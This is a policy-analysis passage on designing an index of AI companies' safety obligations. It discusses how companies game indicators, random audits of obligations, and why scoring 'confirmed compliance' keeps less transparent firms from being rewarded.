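Once companies know what an index measures, they may improve those things and neglect the rest. Human rights researchers have seen governments do this. Mark and colleagues write that leaders know which rights are commonly measured, and often reduce violations of those rights while continuing or even increasing violations of others. The researchers' answer is to measure many rights.

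An AI index could keep a long list of obligations and audit a random part of it each year. Suppose the list has 60 obligations and a company neglects 20 of them. If the index always covered the same 20, the company could neglect only obligations outside that set and get a perfect score every year. If auditors instead drew 20 at random, they would have about a one in 30,000 chance of missing every neglected obligation. The method works only if the auditors have enough access to check whatever they draw.

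Gaming an indicator is sometimes harmless. If a company publishes its test results on time only to improve its score, the public still gets the results. Gaming is a problem when the measured act is much easier than achieving its purpose, as when a company appoints a safety officer but gives the officer no authority. Indicators are harder to game if they record something a company must do to achieve the purpose, such as removing a former employee's access to model weights.

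Another objection is that an index penalises openness. Suppose two companies each meet 14 of the same 20 obligations and violate the other six. One lets reviewers see everything, while the other lets them see so little that coders observe only seven cases of compliance and one violation.

| | Open company | Closed company |
|---|---|---|
| True compliance | 70% | 70% |
| Share of observed cases in compliance | 70% | 88% |
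| Lowest possible score | 70% | 35% |
| Highest possible score | 70% | 95% |

An index that used only the observed cases would reward the closed company for hiding its violations, just as a count of torture allegations can make Sweden look worse than a country with secret prisons. Publishing the range of possible scores avoids this. If journalists insist on a single number, the lowest possible score is the safer choice, and it could be called "confirmed compliance". Using the lowest score also removes one reason to conceal a violation. An obligation that nobody can observe already adds nothing to that score, so a company that admits breaking it loses no points, although it may still suffer from the publicity.

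Companies with good reasons for secrecy could object that they would be penalized too if the index measured confirmed compliance. They could raise their scores by having a reviewer confirm that their controls on model weights work, without publishing how they work. But even a limited audit could be a financial burden for a small developer, so the index would need a common fund to pay for audits to compare companies fairly.
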